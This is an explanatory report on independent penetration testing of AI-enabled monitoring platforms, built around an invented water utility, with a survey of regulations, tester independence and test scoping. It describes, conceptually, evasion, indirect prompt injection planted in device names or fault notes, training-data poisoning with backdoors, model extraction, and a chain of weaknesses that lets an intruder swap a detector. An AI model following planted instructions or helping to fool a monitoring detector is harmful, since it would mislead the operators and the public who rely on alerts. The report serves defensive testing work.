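# Independent penetration testing of AI-enabled monitoring platforms: scope, practice and limits

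## What is an AI-enabled monitoring platform, and what does it mean to test one by attacking it?

An AI-enabled monitoring platform is a computer system that collects data about people, machines or networks and uses learned models to score the data, raise alerts or advise operators. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies use these platforms to spot intruders on their networks, hospitals to watch patients' vital signs, and plant engineers to watch pumps and turbines. People act on the alerts, and they can't tell a suppressed alert from a period when nothing went wrong. Some owners therefore hire outsiders to carry out a penetration test, which means attacking the platform with permission and reporting how far they got.

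### The parts of a platform

Data enters through collectors, which are sensors, cameras, small programs that copy a computer's event records, and the gateway devices that forward their data. Collectors are often the most exposed part because many of them sit in places the owner cannot guard, such as a street cabinet or an employee's laptop. They send their readings to a message queue, which holds records until the next program is ready for them. The records then go into storage, typically a fast database for recent readings and a cheaper archive for older ones.

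The path splits in two here. On one branch, a scheduled training job reads past data from storage, turns it into features (the numbers a model takes as input, such as average pressure over the last hour) and fits a model to them. The job saves the model in a model registry, which keeps every version and records which one is in use. The inference server loads that version. On the other branch, new readings go to the inference server, which runs the model on them and gives each a score. Alert rules turn scores into events; a rule might raise an alarm when the score stays above 0.9 for five minutes. The last component is the operator console, where staff see alerts and silence or escalate them, and where administrators often also manage accounts and thresholds.

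The machine-learning pipeline runs from data collection through storage, training and the model registry to the inference server. Most of it is ordinary software. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) lists credentials, containers, data stores, model registries, inference endpoints and sensors among the conventional resources these systems depend on, and notes that an attacker who compromises these may compromise the whole system. For instance, an intruder who can write to the registry can replace the model without knowing any machine learning. The pipeline also has a feedback loop that most older software lacks. Today's readings later become training data, so whoever influences the readings may also influence the next model.

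*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI-enabled monitoring systems in several fields and how people have fooled them. In network security, the firm Palo Alto Networks reported attacks on a deep-learning detector that looks for malware exchanging messages with its controllers. In image and video analysis, US state workforce agencies used the face-recognition service ID.me to check people claiming unemployment benefit. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. ID.me only marginally fits the definition of a monitoring platform, because it checks people at the point of entry rather than watching continuously. In industry, machine-learning detectors look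 for attacks on the control systems that run a plant, and engineers often retrain them on data from the plant's own operation because the normal signals drift. The successful attacks on the malware detector were a demonstration by researchers, whereas the attempts to fool ID.me came from people seeking money.

### An invented water utility

None of those cases has a full public description of its architecture, limits and testing, so this report uses a single invented platform as its example from here on. The platform's customers are also invented, and its numbers are included only to allow calculations.

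The platform monitors water networks through 4,000 sensors. Its anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal readings look like and scores departures from them, using 20 input features. The platform's operator retrains the detector every month on the last 90 days of data. A language model summarises the alerts and drafts maintenance tickets. Several utilities share one console, and each should see only its own network. Customers' software can also send feature values to a scoring interface and get back a score. The interface accepts at most 60 requests a minute for each key, the credential that identifies a customer. Once a year, an outside firm has ten working days to attack the whole system.

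With a 90-day window and monthly retraining, each reading affects about three successive detectors. The platform goes through twelve detectors a year, and a ten-day test covers one of them, or two if a retraining falls during the test.

The platform also combines two kinds of AI system. Hussein Bahmad, who manages penetration tests at the security firm NVISO, offers a rule of thumb for telling them apart in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (2026). A system that takes fixed features and returns a score or a class is classical machine learning, while one that takes free text and lets it steer its behaviour belongs with the language models. A classifier that feeds a language model is a hybrid, and each half needs its own checks at input, during processing and at output. For the detector, this means checking that feature values stay within bounds and that their distribution has not shifted.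 For the language model, it means checking what text reaches its context (everything it reads before it answers) and what comes out. Bahmad thinks most teams check input and output but neglect the processing stage, where documents and records enter the context, though he gives no count. This gap is easy to picture at the water utility, where all of the summariser's text arrives through the pipeline and nobody types anything to it.

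### What a penetration test is, and its neighbours

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), still the standard American reference, defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The working definition used here adds the contractual side: a penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to exploit weaknesses in a system within an agreed scope, ending in a report. The scope is a written list of which systems, accounts, methods and times are permitted and which are not. An independent tester belongs to a separate organisation and neither built nor runs the system. If the owner later asks the tester to confirm that reported weaknesses are gone, that check is called a retest.

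People buy several other things under similar names. The quickest way to keep them apart is by the question that the buyer wants settled.

| Exercise | Question | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Do these machines show any known weaknesses? | A tool compares the software on gateways and servers with a database of published flaws |
| Compliance audit | Do documents, settings and procedures meet a written standard? | An auditor reads the access policy and checks who holds administrator rights |
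| Penetration test | Can an attacker with this much access and time reach something that matters? | A tester with one utility's operator account tries to read another utility's alerts |
| AI red teaming | Can someone make the model or AI system behave in harmful or unintended ways? | A team writes odd alert texts until the summariser plays down a burst main |
| Accuracy evaluation | How often is the model right on representative data? | Engineers run the detector on past faults and count misses and false alarms |

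Buyers most easily confuse a penetration test with a vulnerability scan, since a tester usually begins with a scan. A scanner matches what it observes against signatures of known flaws, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that it produces many false positives and rates each weakness in isolation. Suppose a sensor gateway has a default password, an account on the message queue has more rights than it needs, and the registry accepts unsigned models. A scanner might rate each of these as minor, if it finds them at all. A tester who combines them can replace the detector while working from a street cabinet. Scarfone and colleagues say that most penetration tests look for such combinations. According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, a vulnerability report identifies a possible weakness, while a penetration test tries to establish whether an adversary can do something meaningful with it.

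Penetration tests can cause damage because testers use real exploits, often on live systems. Scarfone and colleagues say that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. They suggest that testing once a year may be enough, given the cost and possible impact. That advice concerned networks and systems in general, and it is less suited to a platform that replaces its main decision-making component every month.

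A clean penetration test does not make an audit redundant. An auditor mostly reads, and Scarfone and colleagues think this kind of examination is more likely than hands-on testing to turn up weaknesses in policy and configuration, since testers have little time and avoid techniques that might disrupt the system.

An accuracy evaluation differs in a more basic way, because it measures average performance on data that the engineers assume nobody has tampered with. A detector that catches nearly every leak in the historical record may still miss every leak that someone has deliberately disguised. It is also possible to mistake an ordinary model error for a successful attack, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues do not count every model error as a penetration.

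### The dispute over AI red teaming

AI red teaming is the hardest of the related kinds of testing to classify. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines it as a structured testing effort, often adversarial, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. This definition is broad enough to include penetration testing. In practice, AI red teamers often probe a model through its normal interface and never try to break into the servers behind it. A cyber red team, by contrast, imitates a particular kind of adversary against an organisation's defences and follows whatever routes that adversary would take.

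Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, and that both suffer from being kept separate. Using an earlier literature review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, they chart which stages of an engagement the papers cover. All of the AI papers recorded an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or a break-in through ordinary software. Because attackers exploit the weakest component, whether it is AI or ordinary software, Sinha and colleagues propose putting AI specialists into cyber teams, or security specialists into AI teams. They also want everyone to adopt existing cybersecurity conventions: written rules of engagement, explicit models of the adversary,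 and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw works through a formal process with those who must deal with it before it becomes public.

These are counts of papers, and commercial testers publish little of their work. A researcher who studies a model through a public interface may also have had nothing to scan. The counts are therefore good evidence that there are two literatures, but weaker evidence about what happens on a paid engagement.

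Sinha and colleagues also describe the view they reject, that AI systems differ in kind from other software, so AI flaws need their own disclosure centres and bug-bounty schemes, and a cybersecurity frame would fix the wrong structure in place during a period of rapid change. They concede that many model weaknesses have no known fix, which is the best support for this view. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them, for over a decade, with little progress on robustness. A test report designed around patching and retesting every finding is poorly suited to such weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity also has unpatchable flaws, such as the Spectre class of processor vulnerabilities and the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the Internet, and that defenders cope by adding layers and making attacks harder.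 This reply is persuasive about remedies, but it does not show that a tester with a background in network security can recognise a statistical failure, which is presumably why they want mixed teams.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace red teaming from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, through Cold War simulations, to military units whose job was to question plans that everyone else had accepted. They argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in individual generative models. They want to broaden it again, with red teaming at the model level and at a system level that covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the water utility, it might ask why a language model stands between an alarm and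 an engineer. A penetration tester will rarely raise that question, because the scope of the test is limited to the system as given.

Both papers criticise a fixation on the model and want to draw on cybersecurity's experience, but they disagree about what red teaming is for. Sinha and colleagues treat the faithful imitation of an adversary as its defining feature. Majumdar and colleagues think cybersecurity had already narrowed the idea by making it purely adversarial, and they name penetration testing among the narrow technical approaches. Sinha's position is more useful to someone buying a test of a monitoring platform, because it bears directly on who should be on the team and whether they will attack the gateway as well as the summariser. Majumdar's questions about design are good ones, but they belong earlier, before there is a system to attack.

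### How much the tester knows

Testers and their clients classify tests by how much knowledge and access the testers start with. In a black-box test, the testers begin with roughly what a stranger could find out. In a grey-box test, they have some inside knowledge or access, typically user accounts. In a white-box test, they have full access to code, configuration and models. The terms "white hat" and "black hat" testing in the guide by Scarfone and colleagues refer instead to whether the organisation's IT staff know that a test is under way.

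Black-box testing is realistic for the first day, but a real attacker can take months, and testers at the water utility have only ten working days. They would spend some of that time finding out things that the client could have told them in an hour. Giving them accounts and diagrams makes up for part of the missing time. It also simulates an insider, or an outsider who has already got past the first defences. Where a client wants both the outsider's and the insider's view, Scarfone and colleagues advise doing the external part first, so that testers do not carry inside knowledge into it.

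Machine-learning researchers use the same words to describe how much an attacker knows about the model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the learning system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings that engineers choose before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. The same tester can have different levels of access to the platform and to the model. A tester who holds an operator account and a scoring key has grey-box access to the water platform but black-box access to its detector, so a contract that just says "grey-box" leaves it unclear whether anyone will open the model file.

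Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques can fool a classifier through black-box access with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. At 60 requests a minute, 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes. That figure does not apply directly to the water utility, because its twenty features are computed from real pipes and constrain each other. Adversarial inputs have to obey those constraints, and methods from less constrained domains such as images tend to produce inputs that could not occur. Still, the figure is a reason not to treat the rate limit as a defence in itself.

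### Four attacks on the model

The reference works split the subject awkwardly between the trained model and the software around it. Scarfone and colleagues list the weaknesses that penetration tests usually target, including misconfigurations, buffer overflows, poor input validation and wrong file permissions. None of the listed weaknesses lies in a trained model. Vassilev and colleagues cover model-level risks, which lie in what a model has learned or reveals and can exist without any flaw in the surrounding software. They leave conventional attacks on the rest of the platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four of their attacks matter most for a monitoring platform.

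Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output, without changing the model. The input enters through the collectors, for instance from a tampered sensor, and causes the error at the inference server.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that a language model later reads and treats as an instruction, so the attacker never needs to address the model directly. At the water utility, the text could arrive in a device name or a fault note. It would take effect when the language model summarises alerts, a step that sits between the alert rules and the console.

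Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Sometimes the model does this only when a chosen trigger is present, a hidden behaviour that researchers call a backdoor. The attacker can alter the data at the collectors or in storage, and the change takes effect when the training job runs.

Model extraction means rebuilding a model, or a close copy of it, from its answers to many queries. Vassilev and colleagues define it slightly more broadly to include any attack that extracts details of the model's architecture or parameters. Model extraction happens at the inference server's scoring interface and does not change any reading, file or setting on the platform.

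An attacker does not always need a separate entry point for each of these positions on the data path. One false pressure reading from one gateway can act as an evasion attack when it arrives and as a poisoning attack at the next monthly retraining.

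## Who requires independent testing, and how independent is the tester?

Whether the company behind the invented water platform has to commission its yearly test depends on where it sells, whom it serves and what it has promised them. None of the nine instruments described here requires the owner of a monitoring platform to have an outsider attack the trained model at fixed intervals. A voluntary UK code and a European standard derived from it deal with AI security directly, and the EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance, the card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS) covers payments, and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medical devices. Suppliers also show customers a SOC 2 report or a certificate under ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 as evidence of good management.

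| Instrument | Is a test required? | Independent tester? | How often? | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code (voluntary) | Yes, before release and before deployment | Recommended | No fixed interval; recommended after major updates | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (standard) | Same as the UK Code | Recommended | Same as the UK Code | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but no mention of penetration tests | Not for most systems | Before sale; new assessment after a substantial modification | Yes, including poisoning and evasion |
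| DORA, threat-led tests | Yes, for financial firms that authorities select | Outside firm at least every third test | Every three years as a rule | No mention |
| PCI DSS 11.4 | Yes, a penetration test | Yes, but an employee may qualify | Yearly and after significant changes | No mention |
| FDA guidance | Recommended | Recommended where needed | Regular intervals, for example yearly | Yes, in a separate draft |
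| SOC 2 | No penetration test | An outside accountant examines controls | Usually yearly | No |
| ISO 27001 | Security testing, method left open | An outside auditor examines the management system | Yearly audits | No mention |
| ISO 42001 | Verification and validation, method left open | An outside auditor examines the management system | Yearly audits | In general terms |

### The UK Code and the European standard

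The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), requires developers to make sure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. It also requires operators to test again before deployment. But it only recommends that developers and operators use independent testers "with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". A company that builds and runs its own platform counts as both developer and operator, so the company behind the water platform could meet both requirements with its own staff. The Code's glossary doesn't define "independent", so a security engineer at the same company who had no part in building the detector might qualify.

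The Code sets no testing interval. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but a monthly retraining on the same 20 features probably isn't major. If it were, ten-day tests every month would take up 120 days, about half the working year, and each report would describe a detector with only a few weeks left in service.

The UK government's guide to implementing the Code comes closer to describing a real engagement. It suggests periodic penetration tests and external, accredited testers. Its worked example of a fraud detector is the closest to the water platform's anomaly detector. The guide gives high priority to both evasion and backdoor poisoning attacks on the fraud detector, but the penetration test it proposes names only evasion. The guide also tells owners to take relevant items from the OWASP AI Exchange, a public catalogue of AI threats. This might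 add poisoning to the test, but an owner who copies the example without checking the catalogue will miss it.

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the Code's testing provisions almost unchanged. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, still requires testing ("shall") but only recommends an independent tester ("should"). The provisions now have the status of a European standard, which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse, withdrawing any conflicting national standard by the same date. The standard is binding only where a law or contract refers to it, but a utility can now cite it in a tender. A utility that wants an outside tester has to add that to the contract, because a supplier can comply with every "shall" without hiring one.

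It is less clear how anyone would check compliance. EN 304 223 refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK, described the companion document as still in development.

That same month, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuous conformity assessment, arguing that point-in-time audits are "no longer sufficient" for systems that change through retraining, such as the water platform. Automated checks could confirm each month that the registry still rejects unsigned models, which a yearly test can't do. But they can't replace the tester, because they only cover conditions that somebody thought to specify.

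### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality, but the article doesn't mention penetration tests. Article 9 also requires testing before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which sounds more like an accuracy evaluation than a penetration test.

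Whether a monitoring platform is high-risk depends on what it monitors. The Act's preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure, so the water platform could well qualify. Components that serve only cybersecurity do not qualify on this ground, which excludes many network intrusion detectors. Even where the Act applies to infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance.

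Vendors of remote biometric identification need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they apply harmonised standards, which the European Commission has accepted as a way of showing compliance. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, entered its enquiry stage in May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions. The standard may help an engineer, but it doesn't give the vendor a legal presumption of compliance.

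The rules are also lenient about retraining. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A provider that properly describes its monthly retraining at the start could therefore run dozens of successive detectors under one assessment.

The AI Act relies partly on procedures from other EU product laws. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue that this produces a risk classification that neglects risks specific to AI.

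None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as infrastructure and biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by their own EU safety rules. Many guides still give the old date of August 2026.

### Finance, card payments and medical devices

DORA has the strictest rules on testers. Authorities select certain financial firms for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers use current intelligence to imitate a likely adversary against live systems. The active attack lasts at least twelve weeks, compared with ten working days at the water platform. The firm proposes the scope, and the authority must validate it. Firms may use their own approved testers but must bring in outsiders for at least every third test, and the most significant banks must always use outsiders.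 DORA has no specific provision on trained models. A bank's fraud monitor falls within the test if it supports a critical function, but a realistic attacker may prefer to steal an administrator's password rather than fool the model.

Card companies impose PCI DSS by contract. Under requirement 11.4, a business must arrange penetration tests from inside and outside its network every twelve months and after any significant change. It must fix exploitable weaknesses and have a tester check the fixes. An employee may carry out the tests and retests if they are organisationally independent of the systems they test. This report uses a stricter definition of independence, which requires the tester to come from a separate organisation.

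PCI DSS also requires a supplier that hosts several customers to support their external penetration testing, either by giving them evidence of its own tests or by letting them run their own. The utilities that share the water console would benefit from the same right, but customers outside the card industry have to negotiate for it.

The FDA recommends that medical device makers include penetration test reports in their applications, and that the reports describe the testers' independence and expertise as well as the scope, duration and methods of the tests. It also suggests regular testing after release, such as once a year. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the agency listed data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats to address. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks questions from the officials who decide whether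 the device can be sold. Of the three sector regimes, this is the only one in which an official reviewer is likely to ask about both the tester and the model.

### What the certificates leave out

A supplier asked about testing may produce a certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. A type 1 report covers their design on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way to evaluate controls but don't require it.

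ISO 27001 certifies a system for managing information security. It includes controls on technical vulnerabilities and on security testing during development, but the organisation chooses the methods and may exclude a control with justification. ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to the management of AI, including verification and validation of AI systems. A company can hold all three documents without anyone having tried to break into its platform. A customer learns more by asking whether the auditors saw a penetration test report and asking to read it.

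### Verkada: outside assessment after a breach

The US case against Verkada shows how a regulator can impose outside scrutiny on a monitoring company. Verkada sells security cameras for buildings, which customers manage through a cloud service. According to the security news site Duo, an attacker got into an old server used to build camera firmware in December 2020, after an employee had failed to restore the server's security settings. Verkada learned of this two weeks later, when its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, uncovered the activity. Verkada hired a consulting firm to assess its security, and the firm identified several issues.

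In March 2021 an intruder broke into Verkada's platform. The exposed customer cameras included some in elementary schools, psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). Holyoak was then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency that investigated Verkada.

The government's complaint followed in August 2024. WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists allegations that Verkada had no centralised logging and alerting and did not conduct regular risk assessments, vulnerability scans or penetration tests of its networks and databases. The US Department of Justice's *$2.95M Penalty and Permanent Injunction Resolves Lawsuit Against Verkada Inc* also cites poor access management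 and inadequate encryption. These are ordinary security failures, and a competent tester with no knowledge of machine learning could have found at least some of them.

Verkada settled with the FTC under a court order that requires a comprehensive security programme and regular third-party assessments. Data Protection Report's *Security cameras, CAN-SPAM and reasonable or appropriate security* (2024) gives the order's duration as 20 years, and Verkada's *FTC settlement explained* describes the assessments as biennial, which makes about ten of them. Verkada was not fined for the security failings. The $2.95 million penalty was under CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email, after the FTC accused Verkada of sending more than 30 million commercial emails over three years. Hunton's *FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with Security Camera Firm* calls it the largest penalty the FTC had obtained under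 that law.

Verkada says it had already obtained a SOC 2 type 1 report in 2021, a type 2 report in 2022 and ISO 27001 certification in 2024, but the FTC still required separate assessments. Data Protection Report notes that the order limits what assessors may primarily rely on for their findings. FTC orders of this kind commonly bar assessors from relying primarily on management's assertions, a rule that private buyers could usefully copy.

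Holyoak supported the settlement and the use of independent assessors, but she was concerned that FTC orders increasingly prescribe particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which might become outdated over twenty years. She also feared that long orders would "spawn a cottage industry" of assessors. Her first concern is a serious one for AI platforms, because a list of model attacks written in 2024 would be a poor basis for an assessment in 2044. This is a reason to require tests against current threats and let the tester decide which attacks to include, which is roughly how DORA works.

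### What accreditation certifies

A tester can be fully independent and still not know how to test an AI model. Buyers in the UK usually look for a CREST or CHECK mark. CREST, an international non-profit body, accredits testing companies after reviewing their methods and procedures, and separately examines individual testers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs the CHECK scheme for companies that test government systems and critical national infrastructure.

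Both are useful evidence that a firm will handle data carefully and won't carelessly crash a production server. They are much weaker evidence of AI expertise. The established specialisms for a CHECK team leader are infrastructure and web applications, and CREST's core penetration-testing exams cover similar ground, so a tester can pass them without ever having trained a model.

Under the UK Code, independent testers should have skills relevant to the AI system, yet the UK government's guide lists CHECK as a reference for this provision, alongside catalogues of AI and web threats. CHECK certifies only the conventional part of the job, so the owner has to ask who will be on the team, whether any of them has attacked an anomaly detector rather than a chatbot, and what they reported. The mixed teams that Sinha and colleagues propose would meet this need, but they may be hard to find. DSIT's *Trusted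 third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which includes much besides security testing, and says that independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

The owner of a platform normally chooses and pays the tester, and hopes for a short list of findings. A tester who wants the same contract next year has a reason to keep the client happy. This pressure probably leads to small concessions more often than to invented or concealed findings. For example, the tester might rate a weakness "medium" instead of "high", or not object when the client removes the training server from the scope. Even under an FTC order, the company normally hires and pays its assessor, but the agency can read the findings.

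There is still a good case for letting the vendor pay. Testers need the owner's permission, because many of their techniques would otherwise be crimes. A cooperative owner can also give them a copy of the detector at the start, whereas an outsider without a contract may never reach the registry. When the vendor pays, the people who receive the report can fix the gateway the same day and ask for a retest. It is hard to think of a better arrangement for finding and removing weaknesses. It becomes a problem when the vendor uses the same report to reassure customers, who had no say in what the testers attacked.

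Confidentiality makes that worse. The report usually belongs to the client, and customers may receive only a summary letter. If the letter omits a serious weakness, the tester typically can't disclose it without breaching the contract. Researchers who work without a contract are freer to publish, and they matter in the case of the camera company Flock Safety, discussed later.

The UK Code is firmer about disclosure than about testers. It recommends that developers share test findings with operators ("should"), but requires them to tell operators about AI security threats they cannot resolve ("shall"). Operators must then pass this on to users. The UK government's guide gives a good example of a finding worth sharing: a fraud detector rejects fewer evasion attempts when the transaction involves a vendor the customer already uses. The water platform's detector might similarly be easier to fool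 at pumping stations with erratic histories, and a utility that knew this could add a second sensor at those stations.

Rotating testers reduces familiarity, but new testers take time to learn the platform. If a new testing firm spends two of its ten days doing so, the owner loses a fifth of the test. DORA requires external testers for every third test, but only at firms that use internal testers. Neither the UK Code nor EN 304 223 requires rotation. A sensible compromise is to change the lead tester each year and the testing firm every few years, and to give new testers the old reports.

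The most important concession for the utilities on the shared console to win from the supplier is a say in the scope, because even an honest report can't cover a component that the testers were never allowed to test. They should next ask to see the full list of exclusions and any findings still open after the retest, but they can let the vendor keep paying for the testing.

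## What does the scope include, and what does it leave out?

The owner and the testers agree on a scope before testing starts. The scope limits the test and gives the testers permission to attack. Some firms list the targets in one document and describe how the test will be conducted in another, called the rules of engagement. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints that give the test team authority to carry out defined activities without further permission. "Scope" here covers both documents.

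### Writing the scope

A scope starts with the targets. Scarfone and colleagues recommend listing the network addresses of the systems testers may examine and, separately, those they may not. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a manual by experienced testers, adds that testers should confirm who owns each target before they attack it, since a machine could turn out to belong to a hospital or a government agency. Clients can't give permission on behalf of their cloud providers, so testers need the provider's permission as well.

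Scarfone and colleagues treat systems shared by several organisations the same way. On the water platform, every utility on the console should sign, because a tester who gets past the separation between customers may see any utility's data. The operator can reduce this risk by adding two fictitious utilities to the console and asking the testers to try to get from one to the other.

Each tester should have a separate account so that the operator can track each tester's activity and disable the accounts when the test ends. If the platform uses a learned model, the list of accounts should also cover scoring keys and, in a white-box test, the model file.

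The scope must then state which methods are allowed and which are not, as Scarfone and colleagues put it, "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". This is harder for a platform that learns than for a website. They give creating or modifying files as an example of a prohibited activity. An administrator would not think of a false pressure reading as modifying a file, but the reading ends up in the water platform's training data. The scope must therefore state whether testers may send readings, how they label them, and who deletes them before the next retraining.

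The practical details include working hours and the addresses of the testers' machines, which help administrators tell the test from a real attack. Administrators can also set their intrusion detectors to ignore those addresses. If the platform under test is an intrusion detector, this would disable the detection that the client most wants to test. Commercial terms may narrow the test further. Rapid7's *Vector Command Advanced Scope of Service* provides for some testing to be done remotely and in business hours, with a single retest. A client on such terms learns little about how its staff respond to attacks at night.

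A scope also needs stop conditions, including whether testers must stop if they find a real intruder and who can let them resume. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds. On a monitoring platform, testing must also stop when a live alarm sounds that nobody can explain. This only works if people can reach each other, so the scope lists a main and a substitute contact on each side. At the water utility, it should also give the control room's number. The remaining clauses cover how testers store, send and delete the data they collect, which may include patients' readings or pictures of people who never agreed to a test.

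### The live system or a copy

The live platform is the one an attacker would face, but testing it is risky because people act on its output. A false alarm at a water utility might send a repair crew to the wrong street, and a suppressed alarm might hide a burst main. In a hospital, a test alarm could draw a nurse away from a patient who needs her. Privacy is a problem even when nothing breaks, since a successful tester sees real camera footage or medical data.

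Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing critical live systems outside normal hours if a technique might interrupt them, and bringing in specialists for industrial control systems, which ordinary testers may not know how to handle safely. Hospital wards and water networks run around the clock, so off-hours testing suits them less well than it suits an office network. Owners of monitoring platforms therefore have good reason to offer testers a copy of the system to test. PTES recommends running denial-of-service tests, in which testers try to overload a system, on a copy identical to the live system.

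A copy is rarely identical to the live system. It usually has invented data, new accounts and fewer devices, so it lacks the forgotten permissions that build up over years of use. Nobody would have reproduced Verkada's neglected build server in a clean copy. Tests of live systems can also be misleading, because administrators sometimes tighten the settings for a test and loosen them afterwards.

A test copy may also contain a detector trained on invented readings. That detector differs from the one in service even if the code is identical, so a tester who fools it learns little about the live one. The operator can avoid this by loading the current model file into the copy. For most monitoring platforms, it is probably best for testers to check access and settings on the live system without changing anything, and to do everything that alters readings, alerts or models on the copy. The operator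 should give testers a list of known differences between the two systems, and the report should include it.

### What companies publish

Several companies that sell monitoring or AI products publish descriptions of their penetration tests. These self-reported accounts serve here as examples, not as a sample of the market. ilert's *Penetration Testing* covers a platform that alerts technical staff to incidents. Langfuse's *Penetration Testing* and Future AGI's *Penetration Testing* cover AI-observability products, which record what an AI application receives and produces so that developers can find faults. October, a mental-health company, does not sell a monitoring platform in the strict sense, but its *Independent Penetration Testing* is the most useful of the four on language models.

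| Part of the product | ilert | Langfuse | Future AGI | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | Named | "Application" only | Named | "Application boundary" |
| Interfaces for other software | Named | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Cloud or infrastructure | Named | "Infrastructure" only | Named, with cloud settings | Not named |
| Separation between customers | Named | Not named | Named | Named, between users |
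| Prompt injection | Not named, but "AI agent stack" is | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Training data | Not named | Not named | Not named, but dataset management is | Not named |
| Model behaviour | Not named | Not named | Not named | Jailbreaks and extraction of instructions |

A test may cover parts of a system that its description doesn't name. "Infrastructure and application" could cover nearly anything, so Langfuse customers have to ask for the report summary to find out what was tested. It is still striking that none of the four companies names training data, though there may be an innocent reason. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from Schellman, a firm that sells such tests, bases the scope on where the model comes from. A company that calls a supplier's model still has to protect its access keys and handle the model's output safely.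 If a company trains or fine-tunes a model, Schellman wants testers to examine the training data, possible data leaks and the model's resistance to targeted attacks. A company that trains nothing has no training data to test, but this doesn't explain the omission by the water platform's operator, which trains its own detector.

A list of topics can also suggest more independent testing than has taken place. ilert says that penetration tests cover its AI agent stack, and explains that the scope rotates so that every significant area is reviewed over several years. Its dated history lists four tests by the German firm cure53, from June 2023 to October 2026, but the agent stack is not a focus area in any of them. The agent stack appears only in an April 2026 review by ilert's own security team. ilert deserves credit for publishing the history that shows this. It also says it cooperates with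 tests that customers initiate, at no extra cost.

October ran an automated evaluation of its model in September and warns that this does not renew the penetration test. botBrains, a chatbot supplier, says it hasn't yet commissioned an independent test and relies on software scanning, intrusion detection and its providers' controls in the meantime. That disclosure is more useful to buyers than a claim of "regular testing" with no stated scope.

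### The usual exclusions and what they hide

Most exclusions have a sound legal or practical reason, but each leaves some model-level risk unexamined. Readers may miss this risk if they see only the reason for the exclusion.

Testers usually leave out the cloud provider's and model supplier's systems because the client has no right to authorise an attack on them. The test therefore does not check whether an intruder at the supplier could swap the model or alter the stored readings. The platform's settings on these systems, such as who may open the archive, belong to the client and should stay in scope.

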